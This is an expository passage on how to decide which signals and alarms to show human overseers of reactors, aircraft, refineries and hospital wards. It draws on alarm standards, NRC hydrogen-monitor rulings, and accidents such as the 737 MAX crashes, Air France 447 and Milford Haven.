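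Moving detail to other pages loses the least information, since every signal is still a few button presses away, but each reading takes longer. In the previous section's example, a gauge that needed a look every ten seconds took up 4% of the overseer's viewing time. If finding the page and reading the gauge takes three seconds, the share rises to 30%, and three or four such gauges would take up all of the overseer's time. Separate pages therefore suit signals that people consult occasionally, to plan or to diagnose a fault, much better than signals they have to keep watching.

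The FAA similarly advises that items the crew needs more often, more urgently or for more important tasks should take fewer steps to reach. The crew shouldn't have to memorize the menu structure, the system should always indicate where in the menus they are, and an open menu shouldn't cover required information.

Designers must also decide what happens to an open page when something goes wrong. The KLM UK Training material describes buttons that call up diagrams of 12 aircraft systems, one at a time. Any warning or advisory cancels the diagram. This stops a pilot from studying the fuel system while a hydraulic warning goes unseen, but it can also take away the page the pilot was using to diagnose an earlier fault.

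Pages don't necessarily reduce the total amount of information. In *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) compared the Boeing 737-500 with the newer 787 and the Airbus A320 with the newer A350, and confirmed that the amount of information, most of it visual, had grown. Crews on advanced aircraft now spend much of their information-handling effort finding and verifying uploaded data. Sarter's concerns include data overload, missed changes and the effort of reaching information, but she notes there is little empirical data on how the growth has affected pilots' performance. Her conclusions about the effects rest largely on interviews and general knowledge of human perception.

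### Giving every alarm a response

When control rooms had wired panels, each alarm needed its own light, cabling and space, so adding one often meant giving up another. Digital control systems removed that limit because an engineer could create an alarm by typing in a value. Some installers habitually set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range, and hazard reviews and past mistakes led to more.

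Alarm rationalization is the process of reviewing a system's alarms to decide which should remain alarms. Three documents guide it in the process industries: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, its international counterpart. Their basic rule is that an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. For each candidate alarm, a team that includes operators writes down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. If the team can't name a response, the signal doesn't qualify as an alarm, though it can stay on a display or in the log.

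Applied to the heated tank from the previous section, the results might look like this:

| Candidate alarm | Operator's response | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Water level low | Switch off the element, then check the inflow | High-priority alarm |
| Water too hot | Switch off the element | High-priority alarm |
| Inflow above outflow while the level is steady | Look for a leak or a faulty meter | Low-priority alarm |
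| Heater power above 80% of its range | None, since the controller may need that much | Display only |
| Pump started | None | Log only |

The operator's response also determines where to set the alarm. If the inflow stops, the factory draws 0.10 liters a second from the tank. If the operator needs three minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and switch off the element, the tank will lose 18 liters, so the low-level alarm has to sound while at least that much, plus some allowance for error, remains above the element. An alarm set at 20% of the instrument's range out of habit might sound far too early or too late.

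Aviation has a slightly looser rule. Under guidance collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation, only abnormal conditions that the crew must know about should cause an alert, and the alert must help them determine the appropriate actions, "if any". Pilots can therefore get an alert that requires only awareness. The stricter industrial rule keeps the list shorter, but like the expected value of revealed information (EVRI), it doesn't account for signals that change the operator's understanding without changing the next action. Strict rationalization is safer if such signals move to a display that operators regularly look at.

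### How many alarms are too many

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 give similar target alarm rates for one operator. In steady operation, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes (about 150 a day) is very likely to be acceptable, and about one every five minutes (about 300 a day) is roughly the most an operator can manage. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, the operator should get no more than about ten alarms. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten in ten minutes as the start of an alarm flood.

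These rates rest mainly on industrial experience and judgment about how long people take to deal with an alarm, not on experiments showing where performance collapses. ISA-18.2 presents them as approximate because a suitable rate depends on the process, the operator's skill and the type of alarm. They are at least plausible. If an operator needs five minutes to diagnose an alarm, act and check the result, one alarm every ten minutes takes up half the shift, and one every five minutes takes up all of it. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island could print about 143 alarms in ten minutes and still fell hours behind.

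A daily average can hide an alarm flood. A plant with 144 alarms in a day meets the lower target even if all of them arrive within one hour, at more than two a minute. The rate also doesn't show whether the right alarms exist, and a manager can lower it by deleting useful ones.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested rationalization on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group of 22 used the original alarms, and another of 23 used a system that filtered out the non-critical ones. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood, and the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

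The group with rationalized alarms let the reactor overheat less often (p = 0.034, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if rationalization had no effect). They also kept it under control for longer. The groups performed about equally well in the two scenarios without an alarm flood, which makes sense if filtering helps mainly when there are many alarms.

The result is encouraging but not very strong. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. They also report lower accuracy for the rationalized group in the flood, but they define accuracy as a squared error, where higher is worse, and it's unclear whether they read higher numbers as better or worse. Experienced operators might benefit less because they already know which alarms to ignore.

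### Fixed and learned filters

Rationalization determines which alarms exist, and a filter then selects which of them to show at any given moment. The simplest filters are fixed rules, such as "if the pump has stopped, hide its low-flow alarm". This rule is meant to remove an alarm that gives the operator no new information, and anyone can read it and check for cases in which it does harm. For example, if the pump stops by itself and has no separate alarm for stopping, the rule hides the only warning. An engineer can fix this by hiding the low-flow alarm only after an operator has stopped the pump on purpose.

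A learned filter gets its rule from data, such as past alarms that experts have labeled or records of which alarms operators acted on. A simple version is logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds them up to a total z, and turns the total into a probability that the alarm matters:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose training produces z = −1 + 3 × (level falling) − 4 × (pump stopped), where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. The filter hides the low-flow alarm if the probability is below 20%.

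| Pump | Level | z | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Steady | −1 | 27% | Shown |
| Running | Falling | 2 | 88% | Shown |
| Stopped | Steady | −5 | 0.7% | Hidden |
| Stopped | Falling | −2 | 12% | Hidden |

This learned filter does exactly what the fixed rule does, and a reviewer can check all four cases. A larger filter is harder to check, since thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations. A reviewer can still reason about thirty separate weights, but not about the many thousands in a neural network. For those, the reviewer has to rely on tests with sample cases. Retraining can also change a filter's behavior without anyone deciding to change it. If new data move the last weight from −4 to −3, the probability in the bottom row rises to 27% and the alarm appears.

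The boundary is not quite this sharp, since 2,000 interacting suppression rules may be harder to understand than a small regression model. The practical test is whether a reviewer can list the conditions that would hide an important alarm, and whether that list stays accurate until someone approves a change.

Learned filters can pick up patterns across many signals that no engineer would think to write down. But serious accidents are rare, so the training data contain few examples of the alarms that matter most. Training on operators' past behavior is also risky. If operators habitually ignored an alarm because it was usually false, the filter learns to hide it. Nobody then responds to the alarm, and in the next round of training the lack of response becomes further evidence that it was unimportant.

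A learned model can also monitor the operator. Amazu and colleagues used logistic regression and Bayesian networks, a type of probability model, to predict errors from control-room logs, so that operators could get help before making a mistake. The logs included how quickly people reacted, how many alarms they acknowledged or silenced, and how many plant screens they opened. A filter could use the same predictions to decide when to show fewer alarms, but the evidence so far doesn't support letting it make that decision. In an earlier study that Amazu and colleagues describe, the better models classified a crew's mental workload correctly only 61% of the time, and about 72% when trained for a single operator.

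With accuracy in that range, a filter that suppresses alarms needs more safeguards than one that only ranks them. When a filter only ranks alarms, the badly ranked ones are further down the list, where an operator with time to scroll can still find them. For a filter that suppresses alarms, engineers can use a fixed rule to exempt the highest-priority ones and keep a count of the hidden ones on the screen. Aviation guidance already calls for a similar indication when alerts don't fit on a display, showing how many more are in memory and how urgent they are.

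## What justifies removing a signal from the display

A designer who shortens a display with any of the methods in the previous section must still show that the overseer can do without the removed signals. In the nuclear record, plants and regulators have argued for this on five grounds: another signal carries the same information, the hazard is smaller than people thought, the cost of showing the signal exceeds the benefit, the signal misleads, or no human action depends on it. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

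### A substitute signal

For the safety parameter display system (SPDS), Lapinsky and colleagues allowed substitutes for the water level in the containment sump, a low point in the reactor building where leaking coolant collects. If other displayed readings show the same leak, the operator loses little when the sump level is missing.

A substitute signal has to stay accurate during the accidents that make the reading important, and normal operation is a poor test of that. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level was a fairly good guide to the total amount of water until the relief valve stuck open.

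Duplicate readings also protect the overseer against a broken instrument. Suppose two gauges show the same quantity, and each is out of service 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The overseer then has no reading 0.01% of the time. Removing one gauge raises this to 1%, a hundredfold increase. If both gauges also depend on the same power supply, which fails 0.5% of the time, the overseer already has no reading about 0.51% of the time. Removing a gauge then raises this to about 1.5%, only a threefold increase. Before calling a signal redundant, a designer needs to know what equipment it shares with its substitute.

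### Hydrogen monitors and a smaller hazard

When reactor fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and releases hydrogen, which can explode inside the containment building. Some boiling-water reactors keep the containment filled with nitrogen, which leaves too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn. Lapinsky and colleagues describe such plants that dropped hydrogen from the SPDS. Leaving it out is justified only while the nitrogen stays in place, so the oxygen reading becomes more important.

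In 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconsidered hydrogen monitoring at every American power reactor. Its earlier rule, from 1978, had told plants to plan for a loss of coolant in which up to 5% of the cladding oxidized. The accident at Three Mile Island oxidized about 45%. As the NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) explains, later research showed that the smaller release in the rule was not large enough to break a containment early. The real danger came from accidents more severe than the plant's design allowed for, and the containments had other protection against those:

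| Containment | Protection against a hydrogen explosion |
|---|---|
| Mark I and Mark II (boiling-water reactors) | A nitrogen atmosphere with less than 4% oxygen |
| Mark III (boiling-water) and ice condenser (pressurized-water) | Igniters that burn the hydrogen before too much builds up |
| Large dry and subatmospheric (pressurized-water) | A large volume, high strength, and the likelihood that a chance spark burns the hydrogen early |

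The NRC deleted the 5% release from the rule and stopped requiring recombiners, which turn hydrogen back into water. It moved hydrogen monitors from Category 1, the strictest class of accident instrument, to Category 3, so plants could generally show the hydrogen reading on request instead of continuously. It moved oxygen monitors only to Category 2, because operators still need them to check that the nitrogen is in place.

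Part of this argument is a matter of definition. Category 1 covers accidents that the plant's design takes into account, so deleting the hydrogen release from those accidents was enough to disqualify the monitors, even though hydrogen from a melting core was as dangerous as before. The stronger part is a risk study, which found that hydrogen monitoring did not significantly affect risk as long as the other protection worked. The exception was Mark III and ice condenser plants whose igniters weren't working, for example in a station blackout, when a plant loses its alternating-current power.

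Bob Christie of Performance Technology petitioned the NRC in 1999 to end the hydrogen monitoring requirement altogether. The agency refused because plant staff use the hydrogen reading to estimate how badly the core is damaged, to confirm that the gas has ignited, and to decide whether to vent the containment. Plants still had to keep monitors that could measure hydrogen continuously after a severe accident, though the equipment no longer had to meet the highest standard.

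The change also weakened the basis for an earlier removal. The NRC had let some plants drop their requirements for a post-accident sampling system, noting that safety-grade hydrogen monitors would be adequate in the early phases of an accident. Those monitors were now losing their safety grade. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2003) states that Category 3 monitors would also be adequate, but the note on this point gives no reason. A series of removals can go wrong in this way if each one relies on a signal that the next one weakens.

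### Whether Fukushima changed the decision

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a prolonged blackout at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Reactor cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The NRC then reviewed its hydrogen rules and the instruments operators would have in such an accident.

The NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Additional Recommendation*, the staff's 2016 assessment of the instruments, reports that Units 1 and 2 lost key readings from the reactor vessels and containments immediately after the flooding. The instruments at Unit 3 lost power nearly 30 hours later. By the time workers restored power, the cores had damaged their surroundings so badly that the readings were questionable.

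The NRC staff agreed that tougher instruments could help operators in some severe accidents, but concluded that requiring them at existing plants would be unlikely to pass the agency's test for new requirements. An earlier analysis had found that making plants' guidelines for managing severe accidents mandatory would reduce the public's risk only slightly, because severe accidents are so unlikely and emergency plans already protect people nearby. The staff argued that if requiring the guidelines wasn't justified, neither was requiring better instruments to support them. Several outside bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, had recommended improvements after Fukushima, but the staff noted that these bodies hadn't weighed costs as the NRC's rules require.

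On hydrogen control, the NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6* also found no need for requirements beyond those already under way, which included stronger vents for Mark I and II containments. In February 2016, the commissioners had approved the staff's plans for closing the remaining Fukushima recommendations (Vietti-Cook, 2016, *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-15-0137*).

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the monitoring rules in October 2011. It argued, among other things, that 90 minutes after the start of emergency cooling was too long to wait for working hydrogen monitors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice of the petition. The agency rejected the petition in *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020), saying it had already considered the issues and the group had offered too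 little new information.

That decision cites simulations of a blackout at the Surry plant in Virginia, which has a large subatmospheric containment. The reactor produced between 250 and 600 kilograms of hydrogen in most runs, and burning hydrogen didn't break the containment early in any of them. For ice condenser plants, early failure was possible only if the igniters didn't work. Plants that rely on igniters now have backup power for them under a 2012 order, and this addresses the exception in the older risk study.

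Fukushima led to years of review, but the hydrogen monitors kept their lower classification. The changes after the accident did more to prevent explosions and keep a few basic readings available in a blackout than to improve the hydrogen reading.

### When showing a signal costs too much

Displaying a signal usually costs the overseer some attention, but in a blackout it also uses up the batteries. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2012, from an industry body called the Nuclear Energy Institute, tells plants to choose a minimum set of readings to keep powered. Typical sets are short:

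| Pressurized-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|
| Steam generator level | Reactor vessel level |
| Steam generator pressure | Reactor vessel pressure |
| Coolant pressure | Containment pressure |
| Coolant temperature | Suppression pool level |
| Containment pressure | Suppression pool temperature |
| Spent fuel pool level | Spent fuel pool level |

The suppression pool is a large body of water that condenses steam from the reactor. The spent fuel pool holds used fuel, and the NRC ordered new level instruments for it after Fukushima.

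Neither list includes hydrogen, radiation or the thermocouples above the core, which gave the most direct evidence of overheating at Three Mile Island. The omission is defensible because the plan is meant for the period before core damage, when operators mainly need to know whether they are removing heat from the core. Each plant must also consider whether it needs other readings to carry out its procedures or recognize imminent damage. Omitting these signals is easier to justify than removing them permanently, because operators can try to recover more instruments later and the guidance provides for portable meters that work without the equipment between the sensor and the control room.

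A Japanese program for severe accident instruments produced different lists, partly because it assumed the worst conditions of a severe accident. It included the water level in the drywell of a boiling-water reactor and in the cavity under a pressurized-water reactor's vessel, neither of which was in the American severe accident guidelines. The NRC staff expected operators to use calculations where they had no reliable direct reading. A minimum list depends heavily on which accident its designers assume, so a plant that adopts one should also adopt the plan for when that assumption fails.

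The burden on the designer is a weaker reason to leave a signal out. According to Lapinsky and colleagues, some displays lacked intermediate-range neutron readings because they were hard to program. These readings cover the range between the very low power of a shut-down reactor and the high power of normal operation. The programming difficulty may explain the omission, but it doesn't affect whether an operator needs to follow the power through that range.

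The NRC made a similar, and probably worthwhile, compromise when it decided not to require new sensors for the SPDS. But because of that decision, a later designer can't treat a signal's absence from an approved SPDS as evidence that operators don't need that signal.

### When the signal misleads

Inspectors found early on that a bad display could be worse than none. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reported that three of six plants had serious problems with the availability of their safety parameter display system (SPDS). Some of the systems gave such unreliable data that operators avoided them, and the NRC thought they were right to. According to one account from the plants, the system had never run for 24 hours without a failure. The plants kept no logs of how the displays performed, so the inspectors relied on what users and technical staff told them.

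Designers have good reason to stop presenting a misleading signal as reliable, but not necessarily to remove it without a replacement. Removing the relief valve indicator at Three Mile Island would have prevented one error, but the crew would still not have known the valve's position.

It's harder to decide what to do with a sensor that works normally but may fail in an accident. The severe accident guidelines are meant to allow for errors that heat, pressure or radiation may cause, offer other ways to get the same information, and set out what to do if no reliable instrument is left. This seems better than blanking the display, because an implausible reading can be a real warning, as the highest thermocouple readings at Three Mile Island were.

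Instead of removing a doubtful reading, a designer can flag it, show its likely error, or put an independent measurement beside it. Removal makes most sense when none of these works and the wrong value could prompt a dangerous action.

### NuScale and safety without operator action

The American company NuScale Power designed a small reactor that is meant to stay safe in its design-basis accidents without human action. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its 2020 safety evaluation, confirms that the accident analysis does not rely on operator actions. The analysis of how the plant would cope with a common-cause failure in its digital protection equipment does not rely on them either.

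This should leave the design with no Type A variables, which are those operators need for planned manual actions that a safety function depends on. Operators may still need safety displays for other actions. A separate risk analysis, which covers accidents beyond the design basis, identified two important operator actions. The NRC staff checked that the control room had alarms, displays and controls for both, and that trained operators could complete them in the time the analysis assumed.

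Operators also have a safety display and indication system, which shows the minimum set of parameters that define the plant's safety status. Overview screens keep key information always visible in a fixed place, and alarms call attention to abnormal conditions. The NRC later reviewed a newer NuScale design, the US460. *Instrumentation and Controls*, a draft NRC chapter that isn't an official agency position, describes safety-related systems that give operators indications for monitoring the plant after an accident.

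If a signal requires no human action, there is one less reason to display it. But the overseer still has to know whether the automatic systems have worked, and may have to act if they haven't. The NRC staff accepted NuScale's unusually high level of automation but noted that automation can create new kinds of error.

A simpler reactor does not necessarily mean a simpler control room. NuScale's 2020 design had up to 12 reactors under one control room. With 12 reactors, even ten permanently displayed signals per reactor would give the operators 120 to watch, far more than the whole sample list for a conventional plant's safety parameter display system (SPDS). NuScale used automation and overview screens partly to keep this workload manageable.

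### Testing the whole control room

NuScale also wanted to run the plant with fewer licensed operators than the standard rules require. It tested the proposal in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room, where a trained crew worked through difficult scenarios, some with emergencies on several reactors at once. The company measured whether the crew completed their tasks and understood the situation, and how heavy their workload was.

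NRC staff watched one of the test's two weeks. In one scenario, one reactor's power rose unexpectedly. The operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on the display and used other readings from the same reactor to confirm what was happening. The staff judged the crew's performance, understanding and workload acceptable.

A broader test, integrated system validation, then checked whether the people, hardware and software together could operate the plant safely in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. NRC staff observed two of its seven weeks. The test revealed design problems for further study, but the staff saw none that caused operators to make significant errors.

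The NRC reviewed the US460 design before NuScale had finished the control room. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* chapter on the design accepts plans for the unfinished work on two conditions. The crew must meet the acceptance criteria in every validation scenario, either on the first attempt or after the company corrects the failures. Someone must then inspect the finished control room to confirm that it matches the one that passed. A plant licensed this way can't operate until the NRC finds that it has met both conditions.

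Validation is valuable because signals affect one another. Operators may use a seemingly unnecessary reading to check an alarm, and a useful extra page may hide something more important. A test of the whole control room can reveal these effects, which a separate review of each signal may miss.

But a successful test doesn't show that every omission was harmless. Crews can pass every time without a signal if no scenario includes a fault that only that signal would reveal. Having crews run the same accident scenarios with and without the signal would test its removal much more directly. The designer would have to choose accidents in which the missing signal could matter, including some in which the automatic systems or the substitute reading fail.

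### Reactors with a distant overseer

Some developers of microreactors, which produce much less power than even NuScale's units, want to monitor them from another site or let them run largely by themselves. Autonomous operation strengthens the argument from human action, because operators may have no routine adjustments to make. But remote monitoring adds a communication link that can fail. If the display froze when the link went down, it could look exactly like the display of a healthy reactor, so the remote overseer needs to see how old each reading is.

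A developer applying under Part 53 can't assume that automation makes a display unnecessary, because the rules still call for a minimum set of safety parameters. To justify a very small display, the developer would have to explain how the remote overseer would respond if the automation or physical safeguards failed, for example by shutting the reactor down, sending a technician or alerting emergency services.

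The list of signals can still differ from a conventional plant's. For reactors that don't use water as a coolant, the 2003 hydrogen rule required applicants to show how they deal with any combustible gas, using a risk analysis of their specific reactor design. An applicant whose reactor can't produce a dangerous amount of gas has a good argument for leaving out the hydrogen display.

### Who has to make the case

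In American nuclear regulation, the burden of proof generally falls on whoever wants to change the existing requirement. A plant that wants to drop one from its technical specifications, the operating limits in its license, has to apply for an amendment. A requirement must stay if the equipment or condition meets any of four criteria:

- It detects serious deterioration of the boundary that holds the coolant, and indicates this in the control room.
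- The accident analysis assumes it as a starting condition.
- It is part of the main means of dealing with a design accident.
- Operating experience or risk analysis has shown that it matters to public safety.

The NRC decided that hydrogen monitors met none of these. It published a model evaluation for public comment in 2002, received one comment, and then let plants cite the finished version in their applications. Each plant still had to either verify that it had a hydrogen monitoring system capable of diagnosing a severe accident and commit to maintaining it, or commit to developing one. Plants could propose another approach but could expect a longer review.

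The NRC defended the looser treatment partly by citing results from its blackout rule. Before that rule, emergency diesel generators at 11 of 78 surveyed plants averaged below 95% reliability; afterward, only 3 of 102 plants fell short. This evidence is rather indirect because gas monitors are different equipment from diesel generators.

Even in this relatively easy case, the rule took effect four years after Christie's petition. In *Response Sheet*, his vote as an NRC commissioner, McGaffigan remarked that people had expected the rule to be the easiest of the agency's risk-based reactor rules, with the soundest technical basis.

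The burden of justification is reversed when the NRC wants to add a requirement to an existing plant. Unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public, it generally has to improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify the cost. A proposal after Fukushima to require tougher instruments did not meet this standard, although the NRC staff thought the instruments could be useful.

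The starting point can therefore decide the outcome. The NRC neither abolished hydrogen monitoring, as Christie wanted, nor required tougher instruments, as others wanted. If the monitors had never been mandatory, the same evidence might not have been enough to introduce them. A designer who uses the current American list for another kind of machine adopts the results of these rules along with the engineering judgments.

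### Questions for a proposed removal

Whoever proposes to remove a signal should be able to answer the following questions in writing, and someone who doesn't benefit from the removal should check the answers:

1. Will the signal lose its alarm, its permanent place on the display, its page on request, or its sensor?
2. Who uses it now, including in emergencies and after the automatic systems have failed?
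3. In which accidents would it be the earliest or only sign of trouble?
4. If another signal replaces it, does the replacement stay accurate in those accidents, and what equipment do the two share?
5. Did anyone justify an earlier removal by pointing to this signal?
6. What has to remain true for the removal to be safe, and how will the overseer find out if it stops being true?
7. Have trained crews handled the relevant accidents without the signal, in tests that they could have failed?
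8. How quickly can the overseer get the signal back, and what new evidence would lead the designer to restore it?

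## What accidents and experiments show about too few and too many signals

Anyone who removes a signal is predicting that the overseer will cope without it. Accidents sometimes show whether that prediction was right, and experimenters can test it more safely by giving similar people different displays.

### The alert that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked

An airplane's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose. A program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle was high, and originally relied on one sensor at a time. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two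 crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing intended every MAX to have a cockpit message, AOA DISAGREE, that appears when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On more than 80% of the aircraft it could not appear. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) traces the fault to the repair of a different one:

1. In November 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, Collins, that the alert should not depend on an optional dial showing the raw angle of attack.
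2. In May 2015 Boeing noticed that the alert could appear when one side had no valid sensor reading, which made the comparison meaningless.
3. In July 2015 Collins solved this by having the software check that the dial was on the screen before it showed the alert.
4. Boeing tested the repair, found that it solved the original problem, and accepted it. Nobody there appears to have realized that the alert now worked only on aircraft with the dial, which fewer than one in five had.

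Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It decided that the missing alert did not reduce safety and put off the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later its manual for Lion Air still described a working alert. By the time of the first crash, about 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft delivered lacked the alert. Their pilots had reason to think that the sensors agreed whenever no alert appeared.

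Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, listed the missing AOA DISAGREE alert among nine contributing factors, in chronological order and unranked, in *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019). The clearest consequence they found was for maintenance before the accident flight. On the previous flight, the aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and the crew reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude. The maintenance instructions for those two messages called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors but no test of their values. The instructions for AOA DISAGREE called for a check of the values, which were about 21 degrees apart. Had the message appeared, the crew would probably have written it down, and the engineer would then have had a task that could find the fault.

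The KNKT concluded that on the accident flight, the missing message contributed to a significant loss of situational awareness, the crew's grasp of what was happening. It did not conclude that the message would have saved the aircraft. It also listed other factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, a calibration error during an earlier repair, and the absence of MCAS from the flight manuals and training. The crew of the previous flight faced the same indications, also without the alert, and reached Jakarta. They had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer before takeoff, which may have helped.

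Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, and Boeing added that it had never been designed to prompt a specific action by the crew. Under the strict rule for industrial alarms, that would be a reason to remove it. The Lion Air case shows what the rule misses, because the person who needed to act was a mechanic who would read the logbook after landing. A review that asks only what the overseer would do can miss other people who depend on what the overseer sees.

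The same question had come up in 2014, when Boeing staff discussed how to indicate a failure of MCAS. In an email obtained by the House Transportation Committee, an employee asked, "What would the crew do?" and rated the failure as minor with an indication and major without one. Boeing had earlier considered a dedicated light but dropped it because it judged that an existing light for the speed trim system covered the function. The dedicated light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, but in both crashes MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. The light's main benefit would have been to tell pilots that MCAS existed.

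The Lion Air pilots were also overloaded. Just after liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, and several messages appeared. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down while an air traffic controller gave the crew eight heading changes. The first officer took about four minutes after the captain's first instruction to find the right checklist. He asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's radar display used the altitude transmitted by the aircraft itself, so the answer could not show which instrument was wrong.

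Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that the crews in both accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Part of the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) covers the effects of multiple alerts on pilots. It is not certain which alerts the crew saw in the second crash. According to the investigators' analysis in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the flight recorder did not store the airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts, and the voice recording has no conversation about them.

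AOA DISAGREE would have added a message to a crowded cockpit, but it would have pointed to the common cause of the others, much as a single "engine fail" alert does. The more important change after the crashes was to the automation. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and an indicator shows the pilots the disagreement. This removes the hazard even if nobody reads the display in time.

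### Air France 447 and the angle-of-attack dial

An accident nine years before the Lion Air crash had started an argument about whether to show pilots the angle of attack. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ocean a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. For much of the fall its angle of attack was above 35 degrees, but no cockpit instrument displayed it.

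The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, recommended in its 2012 final report that European and American regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly. The speed at which a wing stalls varies, but the angle does not, so the angle is a more direct measure of how close the wing is to stalling.

On Air France 447, pilots could not rely on airspeed as a substitute for angle of attack, because the airspeed readings had failed. This weakens the usual objection to displaying the angle, which is that pilots already get the information from airspeed. Insurance Journal (2019) describes a debate of many years over whether to add the angle to crowded cockpit displays when it is so closely related to airspeed, which pilots already watch. The South China Morning Post's *Boeing inadvertently made 737 MAX alert optional* adds that commercial pilots seldom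 use the raw reading, but rare use on ordinary flights is weak evidence about whether they would need it in an emergency.

Even so, it's uncertain that a dial would have helped. The aircraft's stall warning, which used the angle of attack, sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and none of the pilots mentioned it. The warning then stopped because the software treated the angle as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading recovered and the warning came back. A dial that used the same rule would have gone blank in the deepest part of the stall.

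A pilot needs to see the angle of attack together with some sign of whether the sensors agree. On Air France 447, the angle was informative and the airspeed was wrong. But on Lion Air 610, the captain's angle reading was wrong, so a dial connected to that sensor alone would have shown a stall that wasn't happening.

### Milford Haven and 275 alarms

The standard example of too many signals is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning. Over the next five hours or so, liquid hydrocarbons built up in a vessel whose outlet valve was closed, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, and the explosion injured 26 people.

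Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found in its official 1997 report that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even shared between two people, that is far above the guideline of about ten alarms per operator in ten minutes, and nobody could have read, understood and acted on alarms at that rate.

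The operators had hours before the alarm flood to notice that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, but their screens divided the plant into sections and gave them no overview. The regulator recommended fewer and better prioritized alarms, as well as overview displays that included, where appropriate, summaries of mass and volume balances. Such a balance would also reveal the leak in the heated tank described earlier. Cutting the 275 alarms to 20 would have made the last eleven minutes more manageable, but the operators would still have lacked the reading that explained the problem. The false valve indication also closely resembled the one at Three Mile Island.

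Investigators found both too many signals and too few at Milford Haven and on Lion Air 610. In each case, the overseers had many messages about consequences and none that identified the cause. This is a good reason not to treat the number of signals as the main design choice.

### Alarms on hospital wards

Hospitals have measured alarm overload more thoroughly than refineries have, because their monitors record alarms and they have many patients. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in all, most of them silent. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers reviewed 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% false.

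An alarm can also be accurate but require no action, as when a child's heart rate rises briefly during a feed. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) reviewed video from a children's hospital and found that about 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward had required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more such alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy shifts might explain part of the delay, but one would expect frequent alarms of this kind to slow responses.

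Hospitals can cut the number of alarms substantially. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a ward in Boston that changed its heart-rate limits and required a nurse to attend to certain low-level alarms every time they sounded. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Staff reported no harm from missed events, and emergency calls for patients in crisis fell by half.

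This is good evidence that most of the noise was unnecessary. It's weaker evidence about how patients fared, because the ward had no comparison group and a single ward has so few emergency calls that the number could halve by chance. As in the Danish oximeter trial, the most important outcome is too rare for a study of this size to measure reliably. The ward also made the remaining alarms harder to ignore, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of removing the others.

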